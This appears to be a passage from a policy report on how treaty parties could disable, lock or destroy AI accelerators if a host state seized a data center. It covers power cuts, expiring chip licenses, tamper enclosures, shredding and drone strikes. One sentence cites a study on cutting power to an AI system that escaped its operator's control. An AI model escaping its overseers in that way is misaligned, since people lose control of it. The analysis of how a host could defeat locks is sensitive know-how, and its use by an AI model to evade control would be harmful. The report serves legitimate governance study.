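North Korea restarted its plants with stored equipment that worked as soon as it was reinstalled. A lock removes that advantage, because the host cannot run even a complete cluster without permission from someone abroad. The chips can also keep serving users until a seizure, and an authorized party can unlock them after a false alarm. Locks range from a switch on the power supply to circuits inside the accelerator.

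### Cutting the power

Turning off the electricity is the simplest way to disable a cluster without harming it. The on-site shutdown that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on wouldn't work after a seizure, so other governments would have to cut off the electricity before it reached the site. They could do this if the power came from a neighboring country, or they could attack the grid.

Backup power makes both options much less effective. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied whether US authorities could cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They list six responses, starting with monitoring, and put disconnection from the grid last because it is the least precise and the most costly. They call it a weak backstop, partly because on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that cut them off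 from the grid. Their legal findings concern American officials and companies, so they have little bearing on a seizure, but a host's generators would keep a seized cluster running just as well.

Backup power can last for days. In summer 2025, a fire knocked out a substation in Data Center Alley, in Loudoun County, Virginia. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing the state's environmental regulator, reports that the data centers it served ran on backup power for several days. Data centers can also switch to backup quickly. ZURB's *The Grid Just Told Data Centers It Might Pull the Plug* reports that 3.1 gigawatts of data-center load moved to backup in about 30 seconds after a power line failed near Washington.

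In one day on backup power, the reference site could do 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice what DeepSeek-R1 took to train. A 10^26 FLOP run would take 11.6 days. Diesel generators producing 150 megawatts burn roughly 900,000 liters a day, so the run would need about 300 tanker trucks of fuel, which a government could probably arrange. The parties could ban large backup supplies at monitored sites, but then ordinary blackouts would interrupt legitimate users, and the host could still bring in generators.

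### Removing a small part or erasing a key

Inspectors could instead remove a small part that every server needs. One candidate is the plug-in card that manages the server and its security, which operators can replace without changing the motherboard. The cards from all 12,500 servers would fit in a van. But a host could replace them with similar cards from other data centers.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests pairing components so that each part checks the identity of the others and the machine won't run with a substitute. The host would then need the original card or a way around the check.

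Removing the cards takes too long once a seizure has begun. At five minutes per card, 20 inspectors would need about 52 hours. This measure therefore suits servers that the operator has already switched off.

A chip needs basic software, called firmware, to start. The manufacturer could encrypt the firmware so that the chip can't run without a cryptographic key, a secret number that unlocks encrypted data. Erasing the key takes a fraction of a second, and some commercial security devices already do this when someone tampers with them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests something similar as a precaution against an untrusted country seizing chips. If sensors detected a break-in, the system would wipe its memory and storage, and possibly also the data it needs to start.

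Locking the hardware could keep the host from obtaining trained models, which storing accelerators abroad could not do. The parties would keep copies of the keys in other countries so that they could unlock the hardware later.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that if the lock relies on encrypted firmware, a sophisticated attacker needs to obtain that firmware only once to unlock all its chips, and that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Encrypted calibration settings that differ from chip to chip would be harder to replace, although a host that learned the tuning procedure could recreate them.

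Erasure also needs a trigger, and the host will try to disable the sensors first.

### Permission that runs out

The host can block a remote shutdown command by unplugging a cable. Petrie and colleagues conclude that time-limited permission is the only reliable remote off switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip. The chip needs new permissions to keep working, so a host that cuts off communications also cuts off its supply of them.

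Researchers call this offline licensing. The chip needs no internet connection, since someone can deliver a license by any channel. O'Gara and colleagues describe three components:

- A license is a digital permit for a certain amount of work. It carries a signature to prevent forgery, a serial number to prevent reuse, and a device number so that it works on only one chip.
- A meter counts the work, for instance in clock cycles, which are easy to track and hard to falsify.
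- A throttle stops or slows the chip when the license runs out.

Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a regulator or treaty body give each chip a FLOP budget, and compares this system to a pause button.

Stopping the chips is much safer than slowing them. If the reference site's 100,000 accelerators kept running at 1 percent of normal speed, they would do as much work as 1,000 running at full speed, which is still enough for a 10^24 FLOP run.

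### How an off switch inside the chip would work

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would build the time limit into the accelerator itself. Each chip would contain thousands of small, independent circuits called security blocks. Every block would go through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the part of the chip it controls doesn't work.
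2. The block generates a fresh random number, 128 bits long. The chip's owner sends this number to whoever authorizes its use.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses a private key, kept somewhere else, to sign a license for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. The public key can confirm a signature but can't create one, so a thief gains nothing by reading it.
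5. A valid license increases the allowance by a set amount.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls.

An old license doesn't work again because the block generates a new number each time.

Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing. A fault in one small area spoils the whole calculation, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits next to them. In most computer security, by contrast, an attacker has to find only one weakness.

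The blocks would take up little room on a chip. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 36,000 transistors, and Petrie estimates that a whole block needs about 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would contain about 400 million transistors, or about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

With 10,000 blocks per chip, the reference site would need a billion licenses at each renewal. At 64 bytes per signature, these would total 64 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. If the network failed, a courier could deliver them, or the authorizer could send them by satellite.

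The allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, which makes a power cut much more useful. Inspectors who managed to switch off the racks as they left would leave the host with 100,000 locked accelerators, even if the chips' licenses had weeks left. They would have to cut the power between the backup batteries and the servers, because a grid failure alone wouldn't turn off the chips. The disadvantage is that an accidental loss of power would also lock the chips, and technicians would need new licenses to restart a server even after a routine repair.

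### What existing accelerators can use

These blocks have to go into the chip during manufacturing, so they can't protect existing accelerators. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adding new security hardware to all leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Older chips would then stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. This assumes that companies keep making better chips. If a treaty restricted production, old chips without locks could remain useful indefinitely.

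New firmware is the fastest option. Each Nvidia accelerator reportedly contains 10 to 40 small control processors, and a firmware update might make some of them require a license to run. Nvidia would have to cooperate, because its chips accept only firmware with the right signature. It is unclear how long such a lock would hold against a host with physical access to the chips. Makers of commercial accelerators don't include physical attacks among the threats they consider, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states.

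The parties could also seal existing accelerators in tamper-evident enclosures, which show marks if someone opens them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adapting existing methods to AI hardware would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, with a usable design in one to three years. The marks would help inspectors catch secret tampering, but they would not deter a host that has expelled the inspectors.

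A tamper-responsive enclosure automatically erases the keys (or permanently damages the chip) when its sensors detect a break-in. The sensors can include a wire mesh whose electrical properties change when someone breaks it, and a battery keeps them on if the power fails. Four devices on the market have the top rating under FIPS-140, a US standard for security hardware, but they are much easier to enclose than an accelerator, which can give off 1,200 watts of heat. An accelerator's enclosure has to let air or coolant through without giving an attacker a way in.

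Repairs are another difficulty. If 2 to 5 percent of servers break each month, the rate reported at IBM, 22 to 46 percent of sealed servers would fail at least once within a year. Technicians would have to open them under supervision and restore the keys afterward, and each visit would be an opportunity to tamper. False alarms would add work. With one enclosure per server and one false alarm per enclosure every 10 years, the reference site would have 1,250 false alarms a year, or more than three a day.

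Sealing a whole rack would require fewer enclosures and less redesign, but a single break-in would then expose 72 accelerators.

The table gives the development estimates from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* and a rough judgment of how well each lock would work.

| Lock | Works on existing accelerators? | Time needed | Against secret tampering | Against a host that has openly seized the site |
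|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware that requires a license | Yes, with the manufacturer's help | Shortest, but no figure | Fair | Weak, since one flaw could unlock every chip |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Yes | 1–3 years | Good, with inspections | None |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Probably, if cooling and repairs allow | No figure | Good | Some delay, of unknown length |
| Lock built into the network card | Perhaps | 2–4 years if it fits easily into existing systems | Good, inside an enclosure | Depends on the enclosure |
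| Security hardware inside the chip | No | 3.7–7.9 years | Very good | Probably the longest delay, but unproven |

### Secret thieves and openly hostile states

A lock that stops a thief working in secret may not hold for long against a government that openly controls the building. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to stop a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Such a project can't recruit thousands of engineers or buy unusual equipment without attracting attention. Petrie treats defending against a state with open physical access as a more ambitious goal, and a host government that seizes a site has that access.

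The host government can use national laboratories, ruin thousands of chips while it learns to defeat the locks, and keep trying for as long as other governments let it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says states could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

The effort needed to unlock each chip matters more than whether the host can break the lock at all. If engineers find a flaw they can exploit with software, they might unlock the whole site within days. Progress is much slower if they have to alter each chip physically. Suppose, for illustration, that the host has 50 suitable machines and each needs a week per chip. After six months it would have unlocked 1,300 accelerators, well below the 6,400 that the six-month target for a 10^26 FLOP run allows. But it would have 400 after eight weeks, and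 those could reach 10^24 FLOP in about another month, so even a strong lock gives limited protection against small runs.

Locks also become easier to defeat the longer attackers can study them. O'Gara and colleagues point out that operators replace accelerators after about three years, so manufacturers can fix known flaws in the next generation and attackers have to start again. Under a long halt there might be no next generation, and a host could study the same lock for a decade before seizing anything. Using several lock designs would help, because a method that opens one might not open the others.

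The state that designs or manufactures the chips could also plant a weakness in advance. Petrie recommends auditing the design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips.

### Nvidia's objection to off switches

Nvidia, which would have to build most of these locks, opposes them. In August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, its chief security officer denied that they contained kill switches or backdoors (MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025)). His post, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that they shouldn't have them either, because a built-in off switch would be a single point of failure, a permanent flaw that the user can't control, and a gift to hackers. Nvidia's processors also run CT scanners and air-traffic radar, so a hacker who controlled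 such a switch could do a great deal of damage.

The post compares kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned it after a public backlash.

Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a license, which answers part of the objection. Suppose five parties each hold one key, any three can sign, and thieves have a 5 percent chance of stealing any particular key. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least three keys is about 0.1 percent, compared with 5 percent for a lock with a single key. Petrie and colleagues also want the lock to have an open-source design that every party can inspect, whereas Nvidia is responding to proposals for switches that work without the user's knowledge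 and consent.

An expiring license also fails differently from the switch that Nvidia describes. Someone who stole the keys could run chips without permission, but couldn't turn them off. To turn them off, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or block the delivery of new licenses until the current ones expired. Keeping backup copies of the keys in several places makes them much harder to destroy, and spare communication channels help keep licenses arriving.

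Nvidia's objection that the flaw would be permanent is stronger. Petrie would build the public key into the circuit so that nobody could change it, but then nobody could replace it if the matching private key were stolen. He would limit the damage by giving different batches of chips different keys. Sharing the keys does not reassure an owner who fears that the key holders themselves will withhold permission.

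Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that emergency shutdown systems are standard equipment in refineries and chemical plants. Unlike those systems, which their operators want to work, a lock against seizure has to work when the people running the site are trying to defeat it.

US legislation has so far avoided requiring off switches. The proposed Chip Security Act would make companies verify where exported AI chips are. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill, quotes a passage saying the bill doesn't require a kill switch. However, the bill would also have the government study whether chips need further controls, which could include a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. In November 2026, Congress was negotiating the bill as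 part of the annual defense act and expected to release a final text in December (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

### How long a license should last

Under a 30-day license, a host that seizes the site can use the hardware for up to 30 days. A seizure at a random time would leave 15 days on average, but a host that plans ahead will seize the site just after a renewal. The table shows what the reference site could do before its licenses expired.

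| License length | Work possible before expiry | Enough for 10^24 FLOP? | Enough for 10^26 FLOP? | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP | No | No | 8,760 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No | 365 |
| 7 days | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | 52 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| 90 days | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | 4 |

Licenses have to last less than 11.6 days to prevent a 10^26 FLOP run, and less than 2.8 hours to prevent a 10^24 FLOP run. With licenses that short, any communications outage longer than 2.8 hours would shut down the whole site. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, to leave time to repair a connection. Seven days seems reasonable if the parties are mainly worried about large runs.

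Renewing licenses for a few chips at a time reduces the benefit of seizing the site just after a renewal. If one-thirtieth of the accelerators received a new 30-day license each day, the number still working would fall steadily after a seizure. The site could then perform 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP before the last license expired, instead of 2.6 × 10^26, and would reach 10^26 FLOP after about 16 days instead of 11.6. With seven-day licenses staggered the same way, the total would fall to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

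A host could also save up permission if each license covers a set number of operations, because an idle chip doesn't use any. A host that received 30 days' worth every month and used half of it would have 75 days' worth after the fourth license. The authorizer should therefore limit the allowance a chip can hold. It could also ask for usage reports, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests.

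When the licenses expire before the forbidden run is finished, the breakout time is:

B = C / S + (U − L)

C / S is again the length of the run, and L is the time left on the licenses. U is the time from the seizure until the host breaks the lock. If U is smaller than L, the lock adds no delay. With seven-day licenses and a lock that holds for 60 days, a 10^26 FLOP run would finish about 65 days after the seizure. The lock would have to hold for about 25 days to meet the one-month target and about 177 days to meet the six-month target.

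If the inspectors cut power to the racks before leaving, L would be zero, and the lock could fail a week sooner and still meet both targets. If they did not, a host that only wanted to run a seized model could use the whole site for seven days, and would then need to unlock only one or two servers to keep running it.

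## Destroying hardware in place

Destroying the accelerators could delay a host longer than anything else the parties can do at the site. A host with enough time may break a lock, but it can't repair a thoroughly ruined accelerator and has to find other chips. However, destruction is the only measure the parties can't undo after a false alarm. Its value depends mostly on how many accelerators survive, and a seizure may leave the parties very little time to carry it out.

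### What has to be ruined

The parties have to destroy the accelerator package itself to make the loss last, because a host can replace nearly everything else, possibly even the circuit boards. Repair shops already move graphics chips from broken boards to working ones, so an accelerator on a smashed board may still be usable.

Destroying either the processor or the memory bonded to it is enough to disable an accelerator, but the damage has to be thorough. Manufacturers routinely sell chips with faulty sections switched off, and a host might find a way to switch off the damaged sections of an accelerator that had lost a tenth of its circuits and use the rest.

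Turning off the cooling doesn't destroy accelerators, because they slow down and then shut themselves off before they are badly damaged. Erasing cryptographic keys doesn't destroy them either, so the host can still try to get them working.

Destroying the accelerators also leaves any trained models on the storage drives, so the parties would have to encrypt or erase those separately.

### Four kinds of method

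The table compares four ways to ruin an accelerator. The ratings are rough judgments, since nobody seems to have published tests of any of these methods on a working AI cluster.

| Method | Speed | Completeness | Danger to people | Confirming the result | Existing accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses built into the chip | Under a second, on all chips at once | High, if there are many fuses throughout the chip | Very low | Hard: the chip looks unchanged | No |
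| Electrical damage | Seconds | Uncertain: other parts may fail first and protect the chip | Moderate: shocks and fire | Hard: someone has to test each chip | Perhaps, with changes to the servers |
| Mechanical crushing | About a minute per board, plus removal | Very high for each board that reaches the machine | Moderate: machinery and dust | Easy: the pieces are visible | Yes |
| Heat | Minutes to hours | Uneven | High: fire and toxic smoke | Moderate: burned boards can hold intact chips | Yes |

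Built-in fuses are the best of these methods against a seizure, but they have to be added to the chip during manufacturing. Petrie and colleagues include them as an option in their design for a sealed AI chip. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the chip would blow many microscopic fuses and never work again.

The self-destruct system is deliberately kept separate from everything else so that nobody can set it off remotely. This protects the owner from hackers, but seizing the building doesn't set it off either, so a host could leave the enclosures closed and keep using the chips.

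The fuses are much more useful when combined with expiring licenses. Once the licenses run out, the host has to open the enclosures to attack the locks, and each attempt may destroy a chip. If fuses ruined nine out of ten chips, the host in the earlier example would have only 130 unlocked accelerators after six months instead of 1,300. Even if it used each one as soon as it was unlocked, it would need about six months to reach 10^24 FLOP.

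Electrical damage is less reliable. If the voltage regulators on an accelerator board burn out first, the chip package behind them may survive. Heat is also unreliable, and a fire large enough to ruin 100,000 accelerators would endanger everyone in the building and possibly the neighbors. It would be hard to persuade any owner, insurer or fire department to accept such a system in a building where people work.

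### What the survivors could do

Because accelerators work in parallel, the survivors of a partly destroyed cluster can still do the forbidden run, only more slowly. These are the times for the reference site, assuming that the host gets every survivor working immediately:

| Share destroyed | Accelerators left | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
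| 50 percent | 50,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 90 percent | 10,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 99 percent | 1,000 | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 99.9 percent | 100 | 116 days | 32 years |

Destroying the first 90 percent of a cluster's hardware adds about three and a half months to a 10^26 FLOP run, and destroying another 9 percent adds almost three more years. A team that stops at 90 percent because the job looks nearly finished therefore gives up most of the possible delay.

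To find the share the parties must destroy, let T be the breakout time they want, C the size of the run and S the speed of the intact site:

f = 1 − C / (S × T)

For a 10^26 FLOP run, the one-month target requires destroying about 61 percent of the accelerators and the six-month target about 94 percent. For a 10^24 FLOP run, the shares rise to 99.6 and 99.94 percent. No hurried method is likely to destroy that many, so destruction is mainly a defense against large runs.

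The location of the surviving accelerators also makes some difference. If a team works through the building one hall at a time and soldiers stop it at 90 percent, the host gets 1,250 complete servers. If a method instead ruins 90 percent of the accelerators at random, the 10,000 survivors are scattered over about 7,100 servers, and nearly half of the surviving accelerators have no working neighbor on the same board. The host would have to connect those over slower links or move them to other boards. That might add weeks, but a prepared host with a good repair shop would eventually use them.

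### How long crushing takes

Crushing is the easiest method to trust because anyone can see the result. It is also slow.

If the site keeps ten industrial shredders, each able to destroy one board of eight accelerators per minute, shredding all 12,500 boards would take about 21 hours. Getting the boards to the shredders would take longer. If two people need 10 minutes to remove a board from its server and carry it to a shredder, 60 technicians can deliver 180 boards an hour, so delivering all of them would take about 69 hours. These rates are guesses, and they assume that nobody gets tired and no machine jams.

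| Time before soldiers arrive | Accelerators destroyed | Accelerators left | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 720 | 99,280 | 11.7 days |
| 3 hours | 4,320 | 95,680 | 12.1 days |
| 24 hours | 34,560 | 65,440 | 17.7 days |
| 48 hours | 69,120 | 30,880 | 37.5 days |
| 69 hours | 100,000 | 0 | Never |

A sudden seizure might give staff between a few minutes and a few hours of warning. With three hours' warning, crushing the hardware would delay a 10^26 FLOP run by half a day. To destroy 94 percent of the accelerators in that time, the site would need about 1,300 technicians and 65 shredders, all ready to start at once. The host could also stop the machines by cutting their electricity.

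Foreign intelligence agencies might give several days' warning of a planned seizure, but the parties would then have to destroy about $3 billion of accelerators (at 2025 prices) before any seizure had happened. The owner would probably want to wait for more evidence, and waiting a few hours would use up much of the available time.

Crushing is much better suited to an orderly exit. The 69 hours it requires fit into less than nine working days, and the MIRI draft allows 12 months. Inspectors could watch every board go into the shredder.

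### Three destructions under pressure

Soldiers and diplomats have sometimes had to destroy secret equipment or papers while someone was trying to take them. Three American cases suggest that people in this position destroy less than their plans call for.

On January 23, 1968, North Korean vessels surrounded USS *Pueblo*, an intelligence ship, off North Korea's east coast. The North Koreans boarded more than two hours after first challenging the ship, but the crew began emergency destruction in earnest only when the shooting started, which left them little more than an hour. In a later review, the National Security Agency (NSA) concluded that the crew had destroyed only a small percentage of the classified material aboard.

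The crew had too much material to destroy. The officer who ran the intelligence section said the ship was carrying obsolete publications he had meant to get rid of, and too many copies of others. The crew attacked sturdy metal equipment with hammers and axes and burned papers while under fire. The captain had asked for a faster destruction system before the voyage but hadn't received one.

The staff of the US embassy in Tehran had more warning. A crowd had already occupied the embassy briefly in February 1979, and another attack became likely when the United States admitted the deposed shah that October. When students came over the wall on November 4, some of the staff held out for a few hours behind locked doors and destroyed what they could. The share of the files they destroyed is unclear, but Iranians published dozens of volumes of captured documents.

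Some of those documents had been shredded into long strips, and Iranians patiently pieced many of them back together. Accelerators could also be recovered if the staff concentrate on damage that looks impressive, such as smashed servers and broken boards. A host with months to spare could sort through the wreckage for intact packages.

The crew of a US Navy EP-3E surveillance plane had the least time to destroy sensitive material. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with the plane near Hainan island, and the damaged plane landed at a Chinese airfield about 26 minutes later. The crew kept destroying material until shortly before Chinese soldiers took them off the plane. They used an axe on some equipment and poured coffee into other machines. A joint review by the Navy and the NSA found that some sensitive material had survived, but gave no clear figure for the share destroyed. It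 blamed poor training in emergency destruction. The crew had also spent much of the time trying to keep the badly damaged plane in the air.

In 26 minutes, the 60 technicians in the crushing example would destroy 78 boards, or 0.6 percent of the reference site's accelerators.

These comparisons are imperfect because one surviving codebook can do great harm, while one accelerator does almost none. Drills and better tools could also reduce some of the problems at a data center. But the *Pueblo*'s main problem, too much material for the time available, would be far worse at a site with 12,500 servers. The people inside would also have to start before they were sure that a seizure was under way, and continue after armed men had reached the door.

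### Preparing every server beforehand

If each server or chip contains a device that can destroy the accelerators there without anyone visiting it, destroying 100,000 accelerators takes about as long as destroying one. The remaining question is how many of these devices will fail to work.

If each destruct device works 99 percent of the time and the failures are independent, about 1,000 accelerators survive. That meets the six-month target against a 10^26 FLOP run, which allows up to 6,400 survivors.

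The bigger danger is a fault that stops many devices at once. Suppose one system controls the whole site and has a 10 percent chance of failing completely, perhaps because the host has found and disabled it. Then there is a 90 percent chance that about 1,000 accelerators survive and a 10 percent chance that all 100,000 do.

The parties could instead divide the site into ten halls, each with a separate system that has the same 10 percent chance of failing. All ten systems are extremely unlikely to fail together, but the chance that at least one hall survives rises to 65 percent.

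| Arrangement | Chance of meeting the one-month target | Chance of meeting the six-month target |
|---|---|---|
| One system for the whole site | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Ten separate systems | 99 percent | 35 percent |
| Ten halls, each with two independent systems | More than 99.9 percent | 90 percent |

Splitting the site up therefore makes the shorter target easier to meet and the longer one harder, because a single surviving hall has 10,000 accelerators. Giving each hall a second system solves most of this problem but adds another way for an accident to start. These figures assume that the failures are unrelated, but a host that learns how to disable one system will probably try the same method on the others.

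The parties also need to know beforehand that the devices work, because nobody will be able to check afterward. Inspectors could test a random sample. If 300 tests in a row succeed, the inspectors can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the devices would fail. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, those tests would destroy about $9 million worth of accelerators.

For a 10^24 FLOP run, the six-month target requires that fewer than 0.064 percent fail. Showing this would take about 4,700 tests without a failure, which would cost nearly $150 million and use almost 5 percent of the site.

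A host could also block a "destroy" signal from outside as easily as the "off" signals that Petrie considers unreliable. The parties could instead have the hardware destroy itself when its license expires, but then a long communications failure would permanently wreck a working data center. A much safer arrangement is to have the chips lock when their licenses expire and destroy only those that someone tries to open.

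### Iran's strikes on data centers

If the people and devices inside the building fail to destroy the hardware, other governments could attack the building from outside. Until 2026, nobody had much evidence about what such an attack would do to a modern data center.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third drone came down near one in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline, along with storage, databases and other core services. The Uptime Institute, a data-center industry group cited in the same article, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies. Amazon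 expected a "prolonged" recovery (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026).

Iran's strikes interrupted a service, which is easier than destroying the chips behind it, because a server without electricity is offline even if its processors are undamaged. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes the attacks as partly a way to punish economically important American companies. Iran didn't need to wreck every server to do that, since banks and payment platforms lost services anyway.

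If missiles destroyed two-thirds of the accelerators at the reference site after its seizure, the remaining 33,300 could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 35 days once the host had them running. That delay would meet the one-month target but not the six-month one. If the strike destroyed only the transformers and cooling equipment, all 100,000 accelerators would survive, and the host might have power again within weeks.

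An attacker can at least strike again, whereas a prepared device works only once. The Modern War Institute notes that another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai a month later, and that Iran then declared 18 large technology companies military targets. But a host would not leave its surviving accelerators in the same place for a month. If 30 large trucks can carry 11,700 boards overnight, as estimated earlier, the host could move nearly all of them to other buildings before a second strike. This would make training harder, and each new site would need power and cooling, but the attacker would have to find the new sites before striking again.

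### Sabotage as a standing threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), a deterrence regime based on attacks of this kind and modeled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, by means ranging from covert interference to physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors consider this sabotage relatively easy, and they intend the threat of it to deter such bids.

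MAIM does not require destroying many chips. A cyberattack that corrupts a training run might leave all 100,000 accelerators at the reference site working, and the host could restart from an earlier saved copy. Even if the host lost the whole run, repeating it would take only 11.6 more days. The saboteurs would have to keep breaking in, while the host's engineers learned from each attack and disconnected more equipment from outside networks.

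Covert sabotage can therefore gain a little time. It may be most useful in the first weeks after a seizure, when a badly commissioned cluster already has many faults and another may not attract attention. A strike is more likely to reduce the number of usable accelerators, but it risks war. Two nuclear powers would take that risk each time one seized or bombed the other's data centers.

### Plan A puts the chips within the rival's reach

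The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is meant to make destroying hardware easier and less likely to start a war. The scenario, by Larsen, Dean and four colleagues, is the original text of Plan A. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, delay superintelligence until 2040 and deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction".

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six, explained the mechanism in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two countries would keep building data centers during the deal, so if it collapsed, each could race ahead with ten or even 100 times as much computing power as before. To prevent this, each side must be able to destroy the data centers the other has built since the deal began.

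Plan A recommends combining two measures. New chips would need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. New data centers would also be on foreign soil, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, China could take over the American sites and the United States could take over the Chinese ones.

Kokotajlo expects the people inside a data center to destroy their own accelerators before the other side's troops arrive. That would deny the accelerators to both sides without missile strikes on Northern Virginia, where many American data centers are close to Washington.

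Staff at a foreign site would at least have a good reason to destroy the chips, since they are about to lose them anyway and destroying them keeps them from a rival. By contrast, employees at a site seized by its own government may sympathize with the government or fear prosecution if they wreck its equipment. Even so, Plan A relies heavily on people under threat destroying hardware in a hurry. If the staff of a 100,000-accelerator site in Mongolia had three hours and only shredders, China would capture about 95,700 accelerators. Plan A would then have given China a working cluster, unless the missing codes had already locked it. Plan A's foreign sites therefore need prepared destruction or strong locks at least as much as domestic sites do.

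The host countries would also gain power, since they could destroy or seize the data centers themselves. Kokotajlo thinks that this would make some governments eager to take part, and that negotiators could pick other countries if Canada or Mongolia refused. He also expects difficult bargaining over who can destroy what.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organization Forethought, argues that all this might happen too slowly. Forethought calculates that under Plan A the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040.

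At that speed, taking a few days to detect a violation or reach the data centers could be too slow. The cheating country could fly in troops to defend its sites, and it might have secretly disabled the locks on its chips beforehand. It could also copy its models and research off-site before anyone destroyed the hardware. Forethought suggests keeping each country's military away from its own data centers. With more than two major powers, a country might also have to rely on a rival to destroy a third country's chips.

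Forethought's main worry is that nobody would carry out the destruction. In nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation discourages each side from attacking, but in Plan A it would discourage enforcement. If the United States broke the deal, China would know that destroying American data centers meant losing its own, and might decide it would lose less by racing. The parties would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots able to rebuild them, and by then these could make up most of the physical economy.

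Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge. He says it should be, so that destruction is worth it only when a country fears something even worse, and nobody uses it in a trade dispute. He concedes that if one country seemed likely to build superintelligence safely, others might not dare to act and would have to hope that country was right.

Plan A would also leave many chips untouched, because the threat covers only what countries build after the deal. Forethought notes that countries would keep their earlier computing power in "cold storage", with about 80 percent of it in the United States and 8 percent in China. By 2033, destroying everything else would remove about 99 percent of the world's computing power, leaving only the stock from before the deal.

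If each of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips matched an H100, China's 8 percent would be 1.6 million, or 16 times as many as the reference site has. Those chips could do 10^26 FLOP in about 17 hours once they were out of storage and working together. This is acceptable under Plan A because the plan is meant to return the world to the speed of the race before the deal, whereas a treaty like MIRI's is meant to prevent a run of that size.

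By Forethought's figures, China would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after the destruction. This would give China another reason not to carry out its threat, and the United States might know that.

Forethought instead leans toward banning new data centers and chip factories at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software, which would leave far fewer accelerators to destroy if the agreement failed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable plan, but he prefers to let hardware grow because destroying a data center is easier than uninventing an algorithm.

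## Who decides to disable or destroy, and how accidents happen

A lock or destruct device is useful only if it is triggered during a seizure and at no other time. Forethought feared that governments would not dare to order its use. They could also order it by mistake. Little published work covers both who would decide and how the decision would be carried out. Petrie leaves the choice of authorizer outside the scope of his design and mentions only domestic regulators and members of an international agreement as candidates. Colgan and colleagues find that US proposals for stopping a dangerous AI system concentrate on who should decide and neglect implementation.

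### From warning sign to confirmed result

Using any of these measures takes five steps:

1. **Warning sign.** An inspector, a sensor or an intelligence agency notices something that could mean a seizure.
2. **Confirmation.** Someone checks the sign against a separate source, for instance by calling the inspectors on a satellite phone after the cameras go dark.
3. **Authority.** Whoever has the power to act decides whether to use it.
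4. **Action.** The hardware locks, or someone destroys it.
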